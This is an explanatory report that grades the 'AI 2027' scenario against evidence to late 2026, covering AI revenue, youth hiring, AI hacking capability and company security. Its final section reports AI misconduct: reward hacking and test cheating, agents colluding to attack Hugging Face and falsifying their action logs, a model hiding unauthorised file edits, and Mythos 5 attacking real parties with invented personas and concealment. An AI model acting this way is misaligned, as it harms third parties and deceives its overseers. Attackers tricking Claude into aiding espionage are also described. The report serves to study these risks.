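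Revenue can also look surprisingly low. Steve Newman, who had questioned the authors' 65% grade, wrote in spring 2026 that businesses were struggling to integrate AI into their work. Lifland replied that such anecdotes deserved little weight compared with the "insane revenue trend", which suggested many businesses were adopting AI quickly.

Newman agreed that revenue mattered. He thought that combined revenue of about $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic was "crazy high" for such a young technology, but "crazy low" compared with what their models seemed able to do. He argued that companies would be paying far more for AI if it were as useful as its benchmark scores implied. He took the shortfall as a sign that AI was difficult to adopt and that benchmarks missed some of its weaknesses.

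The two companies' combined revenue has more than doubled since then, to about $130 billion a year, which supports Lifland's point about rapid adoption. It does not refute Newman's explanation, because benchmark scores have risen too. Both could be right, since the level of revenue depends on how useful AI is now, and its growth reflects how quickly that usefulness is changing. Newman's explanation also fits agents' high failure rates on EverydayBench, because a business that has to check everything an agent does will pay less for it than the agent's coding scores might suggest.

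## Have junior and software jobs been disrupted as predicted?

Young people are finding it harder to get jobs that involve work AI can do, including programming, much as *AI 2027* predicted for late 2026. But junior hiring had already slowed when the scenario came out, and researchers disagree about how much of the slowdown AI has caused. Companies have attributed fairly few layoffs to AI.

### What the scenario predicted

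The late 2026 chapter of *AI 2027* makes six claims about jobs:

- AI has started to take jobs, but has also created new ones.
- The job market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil".
- AIs can do everything that a computer science degree teaches.
- People who can manage teams of AIs and check their work are "making a killing".
- Business gurus advise people looking for work that no skill on a CV matters more than knowing how to use AI.
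- Many people fear that the next wave of AIs will take their jobs.

The scenario does not predict mass unemployment or a recession for 2026. In May 2027 the president's advisers are still wondering whether there will be an economic crisis, and OpenBrain's decision not to release its best models gives "some breathing room before any job loss". Companies almost stop hiring programmers in July 2027, after OpenBrain releases a cheap model that is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. The turmoil the scenario describes in late 2026 should therefore be milder than a near-halt in hiring.

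In February, Euronews (2026) described a gloomier scenario in which the American economy enters a recession by mid-2027 and unemployment passes 10% by 2028. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026).

### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which analyses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that appear in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper uses ratings produced with GPT-4 to rank occupations by how easily language models could automate their tasks, and divides the ranking into five groups.

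Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore at about 89% of its original level, which is 19% below the 110% it would have reached if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. The study's headline figure of 19% is this gap between the groups, not the share of young workers' jobs that disappeared.

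Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the same two groups. Across all ages, employment rose by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 6% in the whole sample, so the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses.

The gap for young workers opened because companies hired fewer of them into jobs exposed to AI. The rate at which young workers left or were laid off from those jobs fell.

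How people use AI in an occupation also seems to matter. Anthropic classifies requests to Claude by whether the user is handing over a task or working on it with Claude's help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher for handing over tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly worked with Claude.

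### France and Canada

Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, describes a similar pattern. Since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations whose tasks AI can most easily do or assist. Fewer contracts have also ended, and total employment at firms that report using AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

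Canadian studies more often point to causes other than AI. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that Canadian businesses have hired less since chatbots became available, also regardless of exposure.

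A Statistics Canada study published in November suggests that young people may be finding it harder to get a job but that AI is not necessarily to blame, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026).

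All three countries therefore have weak hiring and few extra layoffs. CSLS (2026) attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in Canadian youth unemployment to weak hiring. The disagreement is about whether hiring has fallen *more* in the jobs that AI can do. If it has fallen equally in all jobs, comparing exposed and unexposed jobs will show no effect of AI, however bad the market is for young people.

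### Why the studies disagree

The answer depends partly on how researchers measure exposure to AI. A rating of what AI could do in an occupation doesn't show whether anyone there uses it. Usage data from one company's chatbot misses people who use other products. Mehdi and Frenette separated exposed jobs that AI is likely to help workers do from those in which it is more likely to replace them. The French comparison of firms relies on what the firms report about their own AI use.

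The results also depend on whom the researchers count. The American payroll sample overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed occupations, and it leaves out companies founded after January 2021. National surveys show a smaller gap in the same direction.

Other changes since 2022 could have hurt the same young workers. Higher interest rates made it more expensive for companies to expand. Employment in exposed occupations had also changed in unusual ways during the pandemic, because people could do many of these jobs from home. Mehdi and Frenette mention population changes and trade tensions with the United States as possible causes in Canada. In *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026), researchers argue that working from home gives companies less reason to hire young people.

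Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, adjusting for other differences between them. The comparison uses firms with data going back to 2018. The intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Difference allowed for | Shortfall in growth of employment at ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Approximate 95% interval |
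|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 10 to 26 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | −1 to 20 |
| All three | 8.0 | −3 to 19 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. Working from home explains a little of it. Allowing for education halves the gap, and the data are then compatible with no effect. Something other than AI may have reduced demand for young graduates, or AI itself may have done so, since it is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. The study cannot distinguish these possibilities and does not estimate how much of the gap AI caused.

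The timing is another reason to doubt that AI is the main cause. By July 2025 the gap was already 15%, having grown by almost half a percentage point a month since ChatGPT's release. Over the next 11 months it grew by about four points, a slightly slower rate, even though coding agents improved greatly and many more people began using them. If AI were the main cause, we might expect the gap to have widened faster. But companies may have been slow to change their hiring, or may have cut it early because they expected AI to improve.

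### Layoffs attributed to AI

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month on average. The count leaves out jobs that companies never advertised and people they did not replace. In June, Goldman estimated that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by a net 11,000 jobs a month.

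The count can also be too high. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a French Treasury paper, warns that companies sometimes use AI as cover for redundancies they make for other reasons. Companies may also cut staff to pay for AI rather than because AI can do the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks layoff announcements, said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs.

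Challenger's monthly figures vary a lot. Employers attributed a record 38,579 job cuts to AI in May 2026, about 40% of all the cuts they announced that month, but only 1,265 in October, the lowest of the year. AI's abilities did not decline between May and October, so the figures must partly reflect the timing of a few large announcements and the reasons companies choose to give.

Heavy job losses could still follow a low count in late 2026. Companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until economic downturns, according to Goldman research reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If they do so again, a recession could bring layoffs that AI had already made possible.

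### Is the market for junior engineers in turmoil?

None of the published scorecards seems to grade the job claims individually, so the verdicts here are new comparisons as of 5 December 2026.

The 19% gap covers jobs from customer service to accounting, so it doesn't directly test the claim about junior software engineers. It also remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that he still found the effect after removing "the entire tech industry".

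Figures for software jobs alone are harder to find. The technology company Digital Applied (2026) cites a Stanford estimate that employment of young software developers has fallen nearly 20% from its 2024 peak. According to Goldman, unemployment among young tech workers has risen and is now higher than among tech workers generally.

| Measure | Result | Turmoil? |
|---|---|---|
| Employment of young software developers | Nearly 20% below its 2024 peak | Yes |
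| Unemployment among young tech workers | Rising, and above the rate for all tech workers | Yes, but the size is unclear |
| Young people leaving AI-exposed jobs, including through layoffs | Less often than in 2022 | No |
| Layoffs attributed to AI, all occupations | 1,265 in October 2026, down from 38,579 in May | No |
| Employment in the most AI-exposed jobs, all ages | Up 4% since November 2022 | No |

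The prediction was right if "turmoil" means that beginners struggle to get hired, though not if it means that companies are dismissing large numbers of programmers. Hiring is the more natural measure of a *job market* for juniors, since most of them are looking for their first or second job. A fall of nearly 20% also fits the scenario's timeline, in which hiring nearly stops only later.

It was also an easy prediction, because anyone who expected the junior market of spring 2025 to stay the same would have got it right too. In interviews for Second Thoughts' *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…*, published within weeks of *AI 2027*, many people said that their companies had practically frozen hiring of junior engineers and data analysts. Some coding schools were closing. The article named AI as one cause, along with a weak technology market in which companies could easily hire experienced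 engineers instead.

### The other job claims

AI has started to take some jobs and create others, as predicted. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 more than the general trend in construction since 2022. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from this would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoff count is incomplete and the construction figure is an estimate relative to a trend. The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished.

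There is little evidence for the claim that people who manage AIs are "making a killing". Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI exposure had affected employment but not base pay. However, base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a software engineer's income. The payroll records also don't identify people who manage AIs, so a few of them could be earning a great deal without affecting the averages. Experienced workers have at least done better than beginners. Among people over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where people mostly use Claude to help with their work.

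Losing a job seems to be harder for older workers, even though they are not the workers companies have stopped hiring. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that workers aged 35 and over are hurt most by AI layoffs, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. This is compatible with the American payroll data, which show how many people have jobs rather than what happens to those who lose them.

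AI can probably do everything taught in a computer science degree, if that means coursework and exams. Models can complete some programming tasks that take a professional a working week, which is longer than most assignments take. But a junior engineer also has to learn a company's unfamiliar code, work out what colleagues want and notice when a plan is wrong. AI agents do worse on open-ended work, which helps explain why companies still hire some beginners.

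The last two claims would have been hard to get wrong. A handful of gurus calling AI the most important skill on a CV would be enough to make the first one true, though nobody seems to have counted them. Fear for jobs was already common when the scenario came out. In a 2025 survey cited by DG Trésor, 62% of French people thought AI put jobs at risk.

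## Did the predicted hacking ability and security failures arrive?

AI became capable at hacking about when *AI 2027* predicted, and by April 2026 the best model was several months ahead of the scenario. The leading companies' security has probably improved more slowly than predicted. In the scenario, China steals a model's weights in February 2027. That date has not arrived yet, and no such theft is publicly known.

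### Hacking ability up to early 2026

In *AI 2027*, the training that teaches Agent-1 to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker by late 2025. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) quantified this. Dean expected the best internal model to score 80% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, in December 2025 and 100% a year later. Public models had reached 82% by the end of 2025, so his first prediction was right. He allowed ten attempts at each problem, while Cybench's public leaderboard counts only one, so the models may have been slightly better than he expected.

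Dean also forecast AI's "hacking horizon". An AI with a 10-minute horizon can do half of the hacking tasks that would take a team of five top professionals 10 minutes. He expected the horizon to rise from 10 minutes at the end of 2024 to 50 minutes at the end of 2025 and five hours at the end of 2026, doubling about every 4.9 months.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks a similar measure. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete with 80% success had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That growth rate is almost the same as Dean's, but the task lengths are not comparable because AISI times individual experts, requires a higher success rate and limits how much text a model can use on each task. No grader seems to have published a comparison of the two growth rates.

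### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

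Anthropic restricted the model to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). The partners now had more trouble confirming, reporting and repairing flaws than finding them.

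AISI tested Mythos on a simulated company network, where an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A newer version of Mythos finished in six of ten and completed a second simulation that no model had finished before.

The first simulation gives a rough check on Dean's forecast. AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. Dean counts an hour of his five-person team as five hours of work, so the simulation would take his team four hours. If the forecast horizon grows steadily, it reaches four hours in mid-November 2026, about seven months after Mythos came out. However, this is a single test with an estimated human time, and Dean's definition covers hacking tasks of every kind. The network also had no defenders, and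 Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

### Was Mythos a large advance?

Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos's hacking ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos on several hacking benchmarks, and no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence and treated finding a flaw and working out how to exploit it as separate skills.

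Mythos was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws. On an index of about 15 benchmarks, it was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead. Part of the confusion arose because some people compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, and others relied on benchmarks where both models already scored near the maximum. Mythos got essentially the maximum score on one such benchmark, Cybench, about eight months before Dean expected a perfect score.

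The evidence about finding flaws is weaker. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might also have found many more flaws with that much funding. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

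Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl is heavily checked software, and its maintainers had already used other AI tools on it. Elsewhere, Mythos raised fewer false alarms than earlier models, which saves people a great deal of checking. Epoch AI concluded that this was probably its main advantage in finding flaws, and that earlier models were already very good at finding them.

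### Does Mythos match Agent-2?

The independent tracker's owner counted Mythos as an early Agent-2, since the story's Agent-2 appears nine months after the date Anthropic announced Mythos. FutureSearch more carefully likened Mythos to Agent-1 in how it acquired its hacking skill, and to Agent-2 in the decision not to release it. Anthropic's security testers attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

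Earlier models already fit Agent-1's loose description, "a good hacker," by the end of 2025, so Mythos is not a late equivalent of Agent-1. Its hacking skill is closer to Agent-2's, but it does not match several other parts of Agent-2's description.

| Agent-2 in January and February 2027 | Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| Only a little worse than the best human hackers | Better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic | Yes, about ten months early |
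| Might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection | Broke out of a restricted test environment when researchers told it to | Not shown |
| Triples the speed of algorithmic progress | Below Anthropic's threshold for doubling the speed of AI progress | No |
| The company does not release it to the public | Only selected organisations had access | Yes, nine months early |
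| Only a small circle knows its full abilities | Anthropic announced them and published a long report | No |

The third row compares similar quantities, because in the scenario, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress doubles overall progress. Anthropic judged in April that Mythos could not compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic also attributed the model's unusually large improvement to causes other than AI speeding up research.

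The motives for restricting the two models may also differ. OpenBrain cites the danger but mainly wants to keep Agent-2 for its own research. Anthropic gave hacking ability as the main reason and noted that its safety policy did not require the restriction. Its staff had been using Mythos since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Counting from the start of internal use, Mythos came ten or eleven months before Agent-2.

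A model with Agent-2's abilities went on general sale in September 2026, whereas in the scenario no company sells one in early 2027. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. That level includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were one level lower, at "High" (OpenAI).

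A reader who thinks AISI's undefended network was too easy a test of Mythos could therefore choose Astra as the first model to match Agent-2's hacking skill. Astra still came about five months earlier than the scenario predicted, though this match relies on OpenAI's assessment of its own product. As of 5 December 2026, the scenario's hacking prediction looks too slow with either model. The scenario also predicted that a company would keep such a model to itself, which Anthropic did in April but OpenAI did not do in September. Anthropic still restricts direct access to its later Mythos 5.1 to people and organisations it has vetted (Anthropic).

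### Use by states and criminals

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain assures the government that Agent-1 will refuse malicious requests. Real attackers were already getting around such refusals in 2025. That August, Anthropic described an extortionist who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more ambitious case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It had detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state. It estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made only four to six important decisions in each operation. The attackers had persuaded Claude to help by misrepresenting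 what the work was for.

Outside security researchers doubted parts of this account. Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that other organisations normally use to confirm such a report or search their own networks. The 80–90% figure was Anthropic's own estimate of how much of the work AI did, and it doesn't measure how well the work turned out. Anthropic also said that the attackers mostly used ordinary hacking tools and that Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so people had to check what it reported.

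Even with those doubts, the case is reasonable evidence that a coding agent could do much of the routine work of hacking by late 2025. It is weak evidence that AI made the group more successful, since the group failed to breach most of its targets.

The evidence for one case comes from Ukraine's computer emergency response team rather than an AI company. In July 2025 the team reported malware that queried a language model during an attack, and linked the malware with moderate confidence to a Russian state hacking group.

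In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators had used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators posted AI-written comments on social media, which attracted little attention.

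These reports cannot show how common such attacks are, because a company that watches for misuse of its own models cannot see what attackers do with open-weights models on their own computers.

### Biological risk classifications

The scenario also predicted that by late 2025 Agent-1 could give substantial help to terrorists designing biological weapons. Companies' published risk classifications for their models offer a rough check on this prediction. In June 2025, OpenAI executives expected upcoming models to reach the company's high-risk classification for biology (Fortune, 2025).

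Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help more capable groups make new ones that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

| Model | Anthropic's classification |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Stronger "ASL-3" safeguards, because Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed them |
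| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | CB-1 safeguards; below CB-2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2, but "a much less clear judgment" |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (by October 2026) | CB-1; below CB-2, with some uncertainty |

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) gives the classification for Opus 4, and Anthropic's report on Mythos 5 gives the one for that model. The stronger safeguards began before late 2025, which fits the scenario's timing. The classifications support the scenario's claim but do not confirm it, because being unable to rule out a danger does not show that it exists. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had passed even CB-1.

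*AI 2027* does not predict an attack in 2025 or 2026. Its co-author Scott Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, described the scenario as "agnostic" about whether an early bioterrorist might get a small boost from AI.

### Security at the companies

The scenario measures OpenBrain's security on RAND's five-level scale. A company at a given level can stop attackers with roughly these resources:

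| Level | Attackers | Budget | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional hackers making low-priority attacks | Up to $10,000 | Weeks |
| 3 | Top criminal gangs and insiders | Up to $1 million | Months |
| 4 | Routine state operations | Up to $10 million | A year |
| 5 | The most capable states' top priorities | Up to $1 billion | Years |

In August 2026 the AI 2027 team judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI deserved security level 3, which OpenBrain reaches in the scenario by the middle of that year. The team was unsure how to count AI agents on the scale, but thought neither company was secure against them yet. They added that the companies might do better if the grade covered only the security of model weights.

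Weights are the fairer test, because the scenario mentions level 3 when it describes the server that holds them. A company reaches a level for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching attackers from stealing them within two months. Dean forecast the security of weights and research secrets separately. He expected OpenBrain to reach level 3 for weights during 2026 but stay at level 2 for secrets, which employees can remember and repeat. The August verdict was therefore stricter than his forecast. Outsiders do not know enough about how companies protect their weights to say whether the forecast was right.

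Two incidents in October 2026 fit Dean's expectation that secrets would remain poorly protected. In one, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

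A company is unlikely to have level 3 security for its business systems if a startup can get into them within 12 hours, because level 3 has to withstand attackers who have months. The intrusion is much weaker evidence about the security of Anthropic's weights, which the startup did not reach.

In the other incident, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October for allegedly hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. Dean had assumed that in 2026 about 1% of the leading company's staff with access to secrets, or 20 people out of 2,000, would be leaking them to China. One unproven accusation is too little evidence to judge whether that number is realistic.

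Companies have tightened some protections as their models have improved. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for GPT-6 Astra and encrypted its checkpoints, the saved copies of the model's weights (Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026)).

### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

As of 5 December 2026, no company or government has publicly reported the theft of a leading American model's weights. This is consistent with the scenario, in which Chinese spies wait to steal Agent-2 instead of taking Agent-1. Training a model on another model's answers can copy some of the other model's abilities without taking its weights.

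At a workshop on AI security in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of the 27 specialists who answered a poll agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American company's model weights before 2030. People who attend such a workshop may be more worried than other specialists, and 2030 is almost three years after the scenario's date for the theft.

A theft could also remain secret. In the story, an AI that monitors network traffic detects the transfer, and OpenBrain's leaders tell the White House. In a separate poll in January 2025, ten participants gave, on average, only a 47% chance that the American government would discover such a theft within a month.

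## Have models misbehaved in the ways the scenario described?

Models have flattered users and hidden failures much as *AI 2027* described. In 2026 some also behaved worse than any model in the scenario does before 2027. During security tests, agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models attacked real organisations that were not part of the tests. Investigators have found that poor instructions and faulty tests explain only part of this behaviour, and they have not established what caused the rest.

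### What the scenario expected

In *AI 2027*, Agent-1 flatters researchers and, in a few staged demonstrations, hides its failures, but incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24 no longer occur in ordinary use.

The scenario attributes the flattery and lies to training. Developers reward a model for answers that get high ratings, but the people or programs rating them can't always tell a true answer from one that only looks true. A footnote gives invented citations as an example. Raters preferred answers with sources, so models learned to make up a source when they had none.

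The scenario's 2027 models behave worse as they become more capable. The descriptions of Agent-2 and Agent-3 come partly from an appendix to the scenario that the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview was mocked by Greenblatt and Kokotajlo* quotes.

| Model | Date | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Mostly has the goals its developers intended, with some flattery |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Honest only about things that training can check; covers up failures, and invents data until honesty training makes this rarer |
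| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Treats rules as an annoying constraint, but appears obedient and so gets to design its successor |

None of these claims is due yet. But *AI 2027 vs. Reality* (2026), a scorecard from February, rated Agent-4's scheming as having arrived more than 18 months early. Its evidence included tests in which models resorted to blackmail 84–96% of the time. This comparison overstates how far off the scenario's timing was and how badly the models have behaved, because *AI 2027* already expects Agent-1 to lie in staged tests. Agent-4 differs from Agent-1 by concealing its aims from its developers during real work. The scorecard also rated flattery as 11 months early by comparing it with Agent-2, although in the scenario Agent-1 is already flattering researchers in late 2025.

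### Flattery and the Grok posts

On 25 April 2025, three weeks after the scenario came out, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI gave the kind of cause the scenario describes. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other rewards that had kept flattery in check.

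The prediction of flattery was right, but it was also easy. *AI 2027* itself cites earlier research that found the same tendency.

The claim about extreme incidents is harder to grade. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, published its "MechaHitler" posts and also praised Hitler publicly. xAI blamed a change to Grok's instructions, which it said had made the chatbot echo users' extremist posts for about 16 hours. The AI Futures Project left open whether the "MechaHitler" posts count against the claim.

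There are good reasons to count Grok's posts, despite the scenario's exception for behaviour that users provoke. The faulty instructions came from the company. The scenario's own examples of extreme incidents also include Bing's chatbot Sydney, which made some of its strangest remarks in 2023 after users had pressed it at length. If Sydney's behaviour counts, Grok's probably should too. The claim therefore looks wrong for 2025 as a whole, although it appears in the chapter on late 2025 and Grok's posts came in July. This verdict, like the others here that aren't attributed to a grader, is new as of 5 December 2026. Grok's posts are better evidence of careless instructions than of goals that a model learned in training.

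### Cheating and concealment in tests

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 did this in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at tasks from RE-Bench, the AI research benchmark. On a broader set of tasks, the rate was under 1%. METR thought o3 cheated more on RE-Bench partly because it could see the code that calculated its score.

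Newer models still cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's time horizon tests. But METR has changed its set of tasks since it tested o3, so the results don't show whether cheating has become more common.

The cheating can be elaborate. BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, a summary of METR's findings, describes an agent that had to design a system for solving problems in the Rust programming language. Instead, it collected 17 existing C++ projects from the internet and repackaged them, which inflated its score tenfold.

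Models have also concealed what they did. FutureSearch reports that in one test, Claude Mythos Preview found a way to edit files it was not allowed to change, then kept the edits out of the files' history. Anthropic has run staged tests on at least 13 models from six companies, and describes cases of agents altering records and hiding changes to code. The scenario's claim about lies in staged tests was therefore right, though it too was easy to predict. *AI 2027* links to earlier tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that had found similar behaviour.

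*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) is the most direct test of the scenario's explanation. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run and taught each one that its grader, which scores its work in training, wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning can teach a model to please whoever scores it. But the run included no safety training, so the result doesn't show how strongly released models have the same tendency.

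### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Each agent had to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve secret text. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and others used an unreleased model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for the others.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to its servers.

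The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the benchmark. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use could not give them access to the flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had found a way to work out every flag without doing the task. However, they expected the scoring program to read the record of their actions and reject flags obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, but OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to evade.

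Of the 533 agents already using the message board before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but that it would help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others.

At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% falsified some entries. All the falsified entries METR noticed were small trials, though it could have missed more sophisticated ones. Whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the scoring program rather than people.

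In the scenario, Agent-1 also hides evidence to get a better score, but it does so in a few staged demonstrations, and no group of agents attacks an outside company in 2026. The scenario even predicts that large groups of Agent-2 copies will be "not very effective". METR's findings partly support this prediction. The agents together did things that none could have done alone, but they sometimes came into conflict, and they had not found a general way to fool the scoring program by 13 July, the end of the period METR studied.

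METR could not answer some of the most important questions. It had no access to the main model involved, which was unreleased, and it relied on AI agents to read most of the records, though they were often unreliable. OpenAI also excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour from the investigation.

### Claude's attacks during security tests

Two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, AISI noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI had been asking agents to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, with internet access on and the developers' safeguards against hacking off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that the agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs.

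Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. It went outside the test in nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 runs (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

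Anthropic had four similar incidents in tests of its own models. It had told the models they had no internet access, but an error left them connected. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used a password or key from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Anthropic (2026) searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incident as severe.

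None of this happened in ordinary use, so the scenario's claim about deployment does not strictly cover it. AISI had no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. But the misbehaviour affected real people and companies. Grading only deployment would miss the most serious misbehaviour of 2026, which the scenario did not predict for that year.

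### Did training cause the attacks?

In the scenario, training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, so the models learn to prioritize success over following the rules. The attacks fit that explanation, but they could also have come from poor instructions, impossible tasks or honest mistakes. Researchers can test these explanations by replaying an incident with one thing changed.

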